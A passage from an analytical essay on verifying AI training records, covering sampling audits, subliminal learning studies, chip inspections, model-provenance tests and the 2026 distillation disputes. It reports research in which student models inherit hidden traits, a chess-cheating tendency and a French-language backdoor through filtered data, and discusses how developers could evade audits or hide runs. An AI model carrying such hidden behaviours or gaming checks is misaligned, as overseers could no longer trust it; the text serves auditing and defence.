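Here p is the share of the whole dataset that the classifier would flag, p̂ is the share it flags in the sample, n is the sample size, and δ is the chance that the limit is wrong. If the classifier flags none of 10,000 entries and the auditors accept a 5% risk of error, the limit is √(3.0/20,000), or about 1.2%, which is 12 times what A claimed. To support the claim, the auditors would need a sample of about 1.5 million entries, with none flagged.

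Hoeffding's inequality works for any share, but it requires more samples than necessary when the content is rare. If the classifier would flag 0.1% of the dataset, the chance that it flags none of n random entries is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 entries. An honest dataset may contain a few exploits, so the auditors should allow for some. They could draw 30,000 entries and accept the claim if the classifier flags no more than 20. A dataset at the 0.1% limit would pass about 3.5% of the time, and one at 0.05% would pass about 92% of the time.

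The auditors also have to sample random positions in the training order rather than random documents, because A can hide exploits in a few long documents. If 0.05% of the documents are about exploits and each is 100 times as long as the others, they make up nearly 5% of the text. Sampling positions also counts a document each time A used it.

Even a correct percentage can reassure B too much, because a small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of text. If A trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% of that is 10 billion tokens. If the exchanges in Anthropic's complaint total 16 billion tokens, as assumed earlier, they would be 0.16% of the data, and A could get the share below 0.1% by adding a little over 6 trillion tokens of ordinary text. B should ask for a limit on the number of tokens as well as the percentage.

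### Classifier errors and disguised text

Classifiers make two kinds of error, and both affect the result:

```
share flagged = s·p + f·(1 − p)
```

In this formula, p is the true share of exploit text, s is the fraction of it that the classifier catches, and f is the fraction of harmless text that it flags. Suppose s is 90% and f is 2%. The classifier would flag 2.00% of a dataset with no exploits and 2.09% of one at the 0.1% limit. The auditors can subtract the expected false alarms, but if f were 1.9% on A's data instead of 2%, their estimate of p would be off by more than the limit itself.

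A 2% error rate is not unusually high. In a study by Gisler and colleagues, a second model rejected about 2% of the paraphrases of neutral sentences that a first model had accepted as faithful. That figure measures disagreement between the two models, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

If A lets people see its data, they could read the roughly 600 entries that the classifier flags in a sample of 30,000 and remove most of the false alarms. They still wouldn't find the exploit text that the classifier missed. If it misses half of all exploit text, a confirmed share of 0.1% means a true share of 0.2%.

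A can also make the classifier miss more. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, A's commitment names the classifier before training, so A can run it on every document and rewrite whatever it flags. The auditors would do better to publish only a hash of their classifier, wait for A to commit to its data, and then reveal the classifier. They would need a new one for A's next model, since A would have seen the old one.

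### Where the text came from

A novel has the same hash whether A bought it or pirated it. Akgül and colleagues have the developer commit to a manifest that lists the source and licence of its data. This prevents A from changing a label later, but the label may have been wrong from the start. They cite the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets.

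B's main suspicion is that another model wrote some of A's data. Research on subliminal learning suggests that auditors may not be able to tell by reading the data. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. According to Gisler and colleagues, the student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

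Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary prose. Faithful paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals, written by a teacher told to love dolphins, raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference still rose by 18 points. Only two of the five animals they tested showed a strong effect, and no human checked the paraphrases systematically. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for tigers with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B.

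More worrying traits can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from a teacher they had steered towards cheating at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In another experiment, a student partly acquired a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. It did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

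In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A company that only collects a rival's answers wouldn't have these probabilities. Training on text alone improved a student's letter counting from 27% to 60% accuracy, but didn't teach a student to predict the outputs of a small random neural network.

### When the effect occurs

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, but researchers disagree about how much else it requires. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of the small matrices that LoRA adds. The effect also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the system prompt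 was the same as in training, but in only 13% when it was empty, compared with 9% for the original model.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step, for LoRA matrices of every size. When Feng's team tuned it separately for each size, the smallest matrices transferred the preference best. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student with the smallest matrices named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. But with 500,000 different lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

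This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA. Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so their figures show what is possible rather than typical. They also tested students with the same system prompt as in training, which leaves the objection about prompts unanswered.

If each list is 100 tokens long, 500,000 lists would hold 50 million tokens. A limit of 0.1% on A's 10 trillion tokens would allow 200 times as much. The students in these experiments trained only on the lists, so the lists would probably have less effect when mixed with so much other text.

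A related effect, phantom transfer, can cross between model families, but the data seem to contain more clues. Feng and colleagues say people and model judges can often find subtle traces of the preference by reading the text. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) suggests that the words that reveal a bias depend on which model wrote the data, so auditors might need to look for different words for each suspected source.

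If A pre-trained its model from fresh random weights, text from B's model probably wouldn't pass on hidden traits in the stronger way, because the two models wouldn't share a starting point. The model that wrote the data and the model trained on it would share one if A had built on a model B released, or if A's older model wrote the fine-tuning data for its successor. In either case, auditors who read the number lists or paraphrases might find nothing wrong. Gisler and colleagues tried keyword searches and model judges, but a better statistical test might still reveal the source. The researchers suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it.

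### What a signature adds

A publisher could sign the Merkle root of its archive together with the licence terms and a date. A would then show a path from each article it used to the signed root. B could confirm that the publisher vouched for those exact bytes and that A hadn't invented the licence.

The signature doesn't show that the publisher's staff wrote the articles, because they may have used B's model without the publisher knowing. A company that supplies human answers for fine-tuning can sign them without knowing whether its workers copied them from a chatbot. An organisation that collects web pages can vouch only for what it downloaded and when. A could even set up a company to sign whatever it needs. B therefore has to judge each signer's honesty and knowledge, much as it judged A's before the audit.

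B could sign its own model's answers too, but A would delete the signatures. Signatures could prove that A used nothing from B's model only if the auditors trusted every signer and rejected all unsigned text, which includes most of the web.

The public data trust that Chan and colleagues propose would act as a single signer. It would collect web text and human feedback and license them to developers. A would then only have to show that every item came from the trust. But the trust would be a national body, so a rival government might not believe it. The trust would also collect web pages without knowing who or what wrote them.

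If A committed to a record of how one of its own models generated some text, the auditors can repeat the process, which gives better evidence than a signature. B will then ask what that model was trained on. A may have a record of that too, but if the chain of models leads back to one downloaded from the internet, B has only the word of whoever released it about its training data.

### What the auditors can sign

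After a successful audit, an accurate statement might read:

> A committed to training run 17 on 3 May. After the run, we replayed 300 randomly chosen segments out of 10,000, and all the results were within the agreed limits. If 1% of the segments had been false, we would have had a 5% chance of missing them all. The committed data share no sequence of 50 tokens with the answers B gave us. Our classifier searched a random sample of 30,000 passages, and readers confirmed 14 of the exploits it flagged. We don't know how many it missed. Named suppliers signed for 40% of the tokens. We have only A's statement about where the rest came from.

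Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are similarly careful to say that their design proves "execution-conformance", meaning that the run is consistent with the procedure the developer declared.

The auditors shouldn't shorten their statement to "A did not copy B's model". A could have paraphrased B's answers, or obtained them through accounts that B never suspected. The auditors also can't say that A's data are licensed, because a supplier may have sold text it didn't own. They can't say the data are harmless either, because a sample of 30,000 passages could easily miss 250 poisoned documents. Their statement applies only to the model from run 17, not to any other model A may have trained.

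## Undisclosed models and hidden training runs

Every test so far starts with a model that A has presented. If A also trained a second model in secret, the record of run 17 would be the same, and so would the result of every replay. More auditors or larger samples wouldn't reveal it. Shavit recommends that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large runs to help establish a common standard, but he acknowledges that this wouldn't prove a company hadn't trained other models.

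### Four cases

| Case | What A does | What a complete transcript of the disclosed model would show |
|---|---|---|
| Secret model | Trains a model and keeps it for its own use | Nothing |
| Secret or stolen parent | Starts from weights that it stole or never declared, trains them further and releases the result | A starting point that no declared run produced |
| Distilled model | Trains on answers from B's model | The answers, but not who wrote them |
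| Swapped model | Has one model audited and offers customers another | Only how A trained the audited model |

A complete transcript is most useful for detecting a hidden parent model, provided that A has to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known pseudorandom generator. Weights stolen from B wouldn't match any such seed. Shavit proposes this rule to stop a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" with the final weights of the one before. Without the rule, A could declare only the final run. If A openly fine-tunes an existing model, the auditors also need the records of that model and every model it descends from.

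A could also combine two of the cases by training a secret model on B's answers, then having that model write new text for run 17. The transcript of run 17 would be complete and accurate, and a search for B's answers would probably find nothing. The auditors would discover the connection only if they asked where the text came from and demanded the secret model's record.

### Is A's product the audited model?

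If A releases its weights, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the hash in the audit. If A keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders see only the model's answers. An auditor could send requests to A's service, run the audited weights on the same requests inside a secure evaluation environment, and compare the two sets of answers. DiFR, the method Amodo is piloting, makes this kind of comparison.

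The auditor's requests have to look like any other customer's, or A could send them to the audited model and everyone else's to a different one. If A used the other model for a random 1% of requests, and each check could tell the two models apart, 300 checks would catch A 95% of the time. But if A used it only for certain customers, such as its own government, an auditor without access to those customers' accounts would not detect it.

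Every update to the product also creates a model with new weights. A would have to commit to each version and add the extra training to its transcript. Otherwise, A could pass the audit and fine-tune the model on B's answers the next day.

### Accounting for the chips

A secret model that never leaves A's offices would escape all these checks, but training a large one still takes thousands of chips for months. B can therefore ask A to account for what its chips did. Shavit proposed a framework for this in 2023:

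1. At random moments, firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) briefly stops the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. It stores a hash of the copy where A can't change it.
2. For each of these snapshots, A supplies a hashed training transcript. A and the auditors check, on computers both sides trust, that the declared training would have produced those weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
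4. Governments track every chip from the factory to its owner, so that A can't keep some out of the draw.

The inspectors must take the snapshots at random times because A could otherwise load false weights just before each one. One chip usually holds only part of a large model, but that part contains millions or billions of numbers, which a different training run would almost never reproduce. If A has no transcript that matches a snapshot, the inspectors know the chip did undeclared work.

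Chips could send their hashes over a network, which would be cheaper than inspections, but A might tamper with its chips to falsify the reports. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see. If A doesn't want inspectors in its data centre, it can remove sensitive parts such as storage from the selected chips and send the chips to a neutral site. These inspections guard against tampering after A receives a chip. Shavit leaves to others the full problem of flaws built in by the manufacturer.

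### How many chips to inspect

The number of inspections depends mainly on how large a share of A's chips the hidden run occupies:

```
q = H/(a·T·C) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm))

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) · Tm/T
```

H is the computation in the hidden run, a is the amount one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips A owns, so H/(a·T·C) is the share of A's chips that the run needs. The term in brackets is the chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot during a monitoring period of Tm days, if it averages f snapshots a day. Multiplying the two gives q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence. The inspectors must examine s chips in each period to have a probability p of catching the run.

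Suppose A owns 100,000 H100s and secretly trains Shavit's trillion-parameter model on about 4,000 of them for a year. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so 95% of the chips in the run will hold one after 30 days. Inspecting a random chip then has a 3.8% chance of exposing A. Fifty-nine inspections spread over the year, or about five a month, would have a 90% chance of catching A.

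Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculates the number of inspections needed for the same 90% chance:

| Hidden run | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year if A owns 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected trillion-parameter model | about 4,000 | 60 | 6,020 |

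The last column matters if a government makes several companies contribute to one run. If ten companies had 100,000 chips each and each supplied 400 of them to the trillion-parameter run, 59 inspections at one company would have only about a 20% chance of finding the run. The inspectors would have to treat all the companies as one owner.

Shavit also estimates the staff needed to monitor the whole world. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a hidden run of about 10²⁵ operations. Finding it would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of inspectors rises in proportion to the number of chips, so 30 million chips would require about 700.

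The method is somewhat weaker if the rule only limits the size of a run. A snapshot taken before the run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because A might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. This weakness doesn't matter if A has to declare every run, since any unexplained snapshot would then be evidence of a violation.

A more serious problem is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to recognise a training run. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips A allows inspectors to monitor. If A exempted 5% of its 100,000 chips, those 5,000 would be enough for the trillion-parameter run.

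### Known data centres and hidden ones

Baker and colleagues distinguish between verifying declared computing and searching for undeclared computing. For declared computing, the auditors check that A produced its models as claimed and that the models have the required properties. Undeclared computing might take place in a data centre that inspectors already know about, in a hidden data centre, or on a large, scattered collection of chips.

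They propose six layers of verification, which would be largely independent of one another:

| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared training | Weakness they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their work | Severe security problems, including suppliers that rivals don't trust |
| Network taps | Inspectors compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
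| Analogue sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a likely need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a secret run | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff contradict one another | Depends on how well they can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

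In a known data centre, inspectors could do the accounting with power meters. They would replay samples of A's declared work and estimate how much power all of it should have used. If the meters showed substantially more, A would have to explain the difference. But the secret trillion-parameter run would occupy only 4% of A's 100,000 chips, so a 4% error in the estimate could hide it. A could also declare slow code, run a faster version that gives the same results, and use the time saved for the secret model. To prevent this, the inspectors would need to know how efficiently each program could run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

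A power meter can't help with a building that nobody has found, so B has to rely on chip tracking, informants, intelligence agencies and perhaps satellite images. Shavit thinks tracking is feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the scale AI training requires. Inspectors could monitor the key machines in these factories by video and record every transfer of chips from the factory to the final buyer. If chips disappeared on the way, whoever held them last would be responsible.

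People may be the best source on hidden sites, because building and running one takes a large staff. If 200 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. In a state that watches its engineers closely, each person's chance may be far below 1%, and their decisions would not be independent because they would all share the same fear.

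Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully developed, and they say they found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But their paper is a working draft without formal peer review, and they expect states to be able to get around the chips, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Only the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation.

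### Small, scattered and older hardware

Both proposals target frontier training. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Shavit excludes consumer graphics cards, partly because monitoring them would mean policing people's personal computers. He notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Governments may be unable to upgrade those chips or even find them. A state could gather enough of them for a run well below the frontier, and every new chip sold without the logging firmware adds to the number available.

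A distillation run can also be small enough to hide on monitored chips. Training a trillion-parameter model on the 16 billion tokens assumed for the exchanges in Anthropic's complaint would take about 10²³ operations, at about six per parameter for each token. At full theoretical speed, 37 H100s could do this in a month. By Shavit's formula, 60 inspections a year would be enough to find a secret frontier model, but inspectors would need about 80,000 to have a 90% chance of finding the fine-tuning run that B suspects among A's 100,000 chips.

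Once A has trained a model, monitoring the training chips also does little to control copies, because someone can copy the weights without leaving a trace and run the model on consumer hardware.

### What the weights reveal about a parent

If a model has no training records, B can still test whether A built it from a particular parent model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models to see whether they started from separate random initializations.

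Like the seed defence, Zhu and colleagues' basic test relies on a random start making every order of a layer's hidden units equally likely. Training usually preserves that order. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The matches come out in random order if the models are unrelated, but if one was derived from the other, the first unit usually matches the first, the second the second, and so on. With only ten units, unrelated models would match in perfect order about once in 3.6 million cases, and the chance is far smaller in real layers, which have thousands of units.

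The test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing at least this much agreement between unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues combine the values from all the layers. They tried the method on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture, which form 210 pairs. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs. These are some of the comparisons with Llama 2:

| Model | Grew from Llama 2? | Difference in outputs (higher means less alike) | p-value from weights |
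|---|---|---|---|
| The first Llama | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| CodeLlama | Yes | −10.62 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Comparing outputs would have misled B here, because the two models derived from Llama 2 differed more from it in their answers than the two unrelated models did. Comparing weights gave the right answer even for Llemma, which had 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally.

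To check for false alarms, Zhu's team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset from different random starts. At four points in training between 100 million and 18 billion tokens, the p-values from the basic test ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so sharing data didn't make the models look related.

A thief could defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after training, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test. In many language models, each input to a layer passes through two sets of weights, and the model multiplies the results unit by unit. Anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working. The second test matches units between the models twice, once for each set, and checks that the two matchings agree.

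This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread as evenly as p-values should be, and every related pair scored close to zero. The team also replaced each of a model's 32 layers, one at a time, with a new layer twice as wide and trained from scratch, and the test still caught the model. A thief who replaced every layer at once might evade it. The test can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had probably used to make a 3-billion-parameter one.

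The test requires both models' weights, which is a problem for B if A keeps its model secret. B also needs a candidate parent, so the test can't find a parent that has been kept secret. A positive result doesn't show which model came first or whether both were derived from a third. If A and B had each started from the same open model, the test would flag their models even though neither took anything from the other. Zhu and colleagues also count a distilled model as independent, because its training starts from its own random weights.

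### Testing a parent through questions alone

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how B can test, without A's weights, whether A's model is a copy of B's. The test uses the order of B's training data. B's model memorizes its most recent training data best, and a copy keeps some of that pattern even after A fine-tunes it.

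B takes a random sample of its training passages and measures how well A's model predicts each one. It subtracts the score of an unrelated reference model, because some passages are easier for any model to predict. It then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the positions of the passages in its training run:

```
ρ = rank correlation( log P_A(x) − log P_ref(x),  position of x )
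```

If B shuffled its data at random and A's model is unrelated, the true correlation is zero. Even a copy usually gives a correlation of only 0.001 to 0.1, so B needs a large sample. A correlation of 0.01 or more over 10,000 passages would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Over a million passages, the chance would be less than 10⁻²³.

The team tested 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo, two families of open models whose training data order is known. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. If B made an accusation only when the p-value was that low, it would falsely accuse an unrelated developer once in 100 million tests. Three of the weakest results came from small models that escaped detection but predicted text much worse than the models they were fine-tuned from.

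For one OLMo model, the test could still detect the order of the data in the model's first training pass after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although it then needed 256 million tokens of queries instead of the usual 5 million. The test also works when A's service returns only text, because B can estimate the probabilities from the words the model generates.

According to its documentation, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on a dataset without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its predictions correlated with the order of the data in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The documentation was almost certainly wrong, and outsiders could discover this only because they had the full order of both datasets.

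B would have to reveal some of its data to convince anyone else. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only the training order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. But B could cheat by measuring which articles A's model predicts best and claiming to have trained on those last. A neutral judge should therefore accept the order only if B committed to it before A released its model.

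A's auditors could run the same test on A's product, using the data order from run 17. A strong correlation would show that the product was probably derived from the audited model. But a version that A had later fine-tuned on B's answers would also pass, so the test wouldn't show that the two models are the same.

When B has only published text, the test is much weaker. One version counts phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data, and it needed several hundred thousand tokens or more even for an unaltered model. Another retrains the last part of B's run with the data in different orders, then checks which resulting model predicts the text best. With small models, 320 tokens were enough, but this version failed after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the amount of data used in the original run.

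None of this settles whether A distilled B's model, because all 41 models started from their parents' weights. A student trained from scratch on B's answers might pick up a faint trace of B's data order, but these experiments don't show that it would.

### The accusations against DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" OpenAI's models, as Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. OpenAI repeated the accusation to a committee of the US Congress in February 2026. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI by then. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

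Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, joined in that September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and they accuse DeepSeek of using American models to train R1 and V3 in reasoning, legal work, writing and other skills.

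Much of the public evidence concerns how companies collected the answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs the agencies tell providers to look for, such as accounts that stay busy day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that act together. These are good signs of automated collection, but they don't show who ran the accounts and can't show what happened to the answers afterwards. The agencies may have better evidence from intelligence work, but a rival government couldn't check it.

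Some of the published details are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the end date would still be wrong. This doesn't refute the accusation, but it shows why B would want a dated training record instead of a summary.

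The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. Even a perfect audit of DeepSeek's chips wouldn't settle this dispute either, because the answers used for distillation were generated on American companies' machines.

The reply from China has mainly been about whether distillation is wrong. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026, Tian Feng, a former head of the Chinese company SenseTime's research institute, said that the whole industry uses the technique and that the accusations were meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate when a company distills its own models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*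 notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on data without permission. These arguments matter for what the rules should be, but they don't show what DeepSeek trained on.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but Zhu and colleagues' test would treat a distilled model as independent. Searching DeepSeek's full training data for the answers Anthropic logged would be more useful, if DeepSeek agreed to it, but the search might still miss rewritten text. OpenAI told Congress that Chinese developers had moved on to multi-stage processes that combine machine-generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training.

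American developers could prepare better evidence for the next dispute. The agencies advise them to vary their answers to suspicious accounts, for example by reaching the same correct result through different reasoning, so that the answers are less useful for training. A developer could choose at random between two equally good versions of each answer and keep a dated commitment to its choices. Later, it could test whether the suspect model prefers the versions the developer sent. With 10,000 independent choices, an unrelated model would agree with about 50% of them, and would agree with 52% or more only about once in 30,000 tests. A rival could weaken the signal by rewriting the answers, and a positive result wouldn't show whether the suspect model was trained on the answers directly or through another model. But the result would be evidence about the suspect model itself, and the developer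 could get it without the rival's records.

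## What rival companies and rival states can come to trust

How far B can rely on the auditors' statement about run 17 depends partly on what would happen to A if the statement proved false. If A and B are companies in the same country, a court can fine A, award damages or order it to hand over documents. If they are governments, no court can reliably do any of these things.

| | Rival companies under one legal system | Rival states |
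|---|---|---|
| Who could appoint auditors | A court, a regulator, or A and B by contract | Each state names its own, perhaps with a neutral third or an international agency |
| What B learns | The verdict, and details that only its outside lawyers and experts may read | Only the agreed verdict |
| What A fears most | Its data and methods reaching a competitor | Theft of its weights, and spying on its data centres |
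| What a lie costs A | Fines, damages, lost customers | Sanctions, or the end of the agreement |
| What B could believe first | A used a licensed dataset, and its declared data contain no exact copy of B's text | A had committed to a particular record by a particular date |

### Auditors under one legal system

Courts already make rivals open their training data to inspection. When the New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI let the plaintiffs' experts search its training data on machines it provided. In November 2024 the publishers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one machine, though they had no reason to think it was deliberate. OpenAI disputed their account. A judge can respond to an incident like this by ordering a new search or more disclosure.

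The law also protects A from its auditors. An auditor who leaked A's data to B could face a lawsuit and lose its licence, if it needed one. AB 1405, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. It does not specify which training records a developer must keep.

With these protections, A and B could accept weaker technology. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers confidential computing probably good enough to protect commercial models, but not state secrets that a great power is determined to steal.

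Many of the distillation disputes of 2026 fit neither column of the table neatly. Anthropic and DeepSeek are both companies, but an American court can't send an expert into a data centre in China. The court might fine DeepSeek or restrict its American business, but Anthropic would still need the Chinese government's cooperation to have anyone check the training record.

### Auditors between states

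Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each government is working with all of its domestic companies. An American audit firm would then count as part of the American side, however independent it was at home.

For the similar problem of overseeing secure chip production, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests using an international body with staff or monitors from the member states, separate oversight by each major state, or both. For a training audit, separate teams would be easier to trust, while a joint body could set the procedure and keep the published commitments. A would probably demand a right to refuse individual inspectors, as states have with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). B would need a limit on refusals, or A could turn away every competent inspector.

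States could verify little today of what they would want to know. Harack and colleagues rate rules about computing in data centres as unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify a pooled research project, because the members would see how it used their resources.

### When cheating pays

Whether a lie pays depends on the chance of detection p, the penalty L and the gain G, as before, but also on whether A keeps the gain after exposure. Honesty pays better if:

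```
p·L > (1 − p)·G     when exposure also takes away the gain
p·L > G             when A keeps the gain
```

If A trained its model on answers from B's model, A might well keep the abilities it gained even after paying a fine, because they stay in the weights. A regulator can prevent this by ordering A to delete the model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 with the photo company Everalbum.

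Suppose A hid the exchanges in Anthropic's complaint, which would fill 16 of its 10,000 segments, and the auditors rely on random replay alone:

| Segments replayed | Chance of detection | Penalty needed if A loses the gain | Penalty needed if A keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 5.8 × G | 6.8 × G |
| 300 | 38% | 1.6 × G | 2.6 × G |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.25 × G | 1.25 × G |

If copying saved A $100 million and the penalty were $300 million, 100 replays wouldn't deter A. With 300 replays, A would expect to lose slightly more than it gained, even if it kept the model. But if A could explain away half of all detected mismatches as faults, its risk of being penalized would fall to 19%, and the penalty would have to exceed $525 million.

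Between states, the main penalty may be that the other side stops cooperating. Aarne and Petrie model a treaty on AI development between two powers. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and treat both a catastrophe and losing an AI race as worth 0. A state has no reason to cheat if:

```
W · (1 − R) · q < 1
```

W is the value of winning the race, R is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. With the example values of W = 1.5 and R = 10%, a state benefits from cheating only if q is above 74%.

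The model doesn't include the chance of detection directly, but we can add it with two assumptions. Suppose a state that cheats undetected has a 90% chance of winning, and one that is found out early has a 50% chance because its rival responds in time. Then q = 0.9 − 0.4p, and with R still at 10%:

| Value of winning (W) | Highest q at which cheating doesn't pay | Chance of early detection needed |
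|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 40% |
| 2 | 56% | 86% |
| 2.5 | 44% | Even 100% isn't enough |

Shavit's 59 chip inspections a year would have a 90% chance of finding a secret trillion-parameter run, which would meet the first two requirements if the run were found early enough. In the last row, even certain detection would not be enough, because the cheater would still have a 50% chance of winning something it values very highly. Greater fear of catastrophe makes the treaty more stable. With W = 2 and R at one third, q could be as high as 75%.

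Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, and that cheating may therefore be more tempting than their model suggests. In their model, every violation also ends the agreement. But a government is unlikely to abandon a treaty because A trained a model on some of B's chatbot answers. If A knows that exposure would bring almost no penalty, no number of replays will deter it. The treaty needs smaller penalties that B would be willing to use, such as a year of extra inspections at A's expense. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust.

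### After a failed check

A mismatch between the record and the replay could come from fraud, a software bug or a hardware fault. Cankaya warns that detection won't deter A if A can always blame a malfunction, and that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if B treats every bug as a deliberate violation.

False alarms could easily outnumber the frauds that the test catches. Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that A falsified 1% of its record, and the auditor replays 100 segments with the limits set by Su and colleagues. An honest record would fail about 5% of the time, and a falsified one would fail about 65% of the time. After one failure, the chance that A cheated is only about 41%. If repeating the test would clear 19 out of 20 honest records that had failed, a second failure would raise the chance that A cheated to 93%.

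Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but doesn't specify the steps. For A's record, they might be:

1. The auditors replay the segment on another machine. If the fault was in their own equipment, the mismatch should disappear.
2. A and the auditors narrow the dispute to one training step and one operation, as in the refereed procedure of Arun and colleagues.
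3. A explains the mismatch and supplies evidence that the auditors can test.
4. If the explanation fails, A opens the neighbouring segments and its maintenance logs, and lets the auditors interview the engineers.
5. If A hasn't explained the mismatch by a fixed deadline, the auditors report that it failed the audit.

The third step matters most, because a fault in A's original run will cause a mismatch in every replay. If A says a chip flipped one bit, it can repeat the step with that bit flipped. Where replay is exact, this should produce the recorded weights, and a single flipped bit couldn't reproduce the effect of a batch of undeclared text. If A says it gave the auditors the wrong version of its software, it should supply the right one and show that it had committed to that version before the challenge.

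B could also have its auditor invent failures so that B can see more of A's secrets. A should therefore have to open more records only after another auditor has reproduced the mismatch. A developer that can't explain a mismatch by the deadline would lose its certificate, but it would not face the penalty for lying without a finding of fraud, because an honest developer may be unable to explain an old bug.

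### Lessons from weapons inspections

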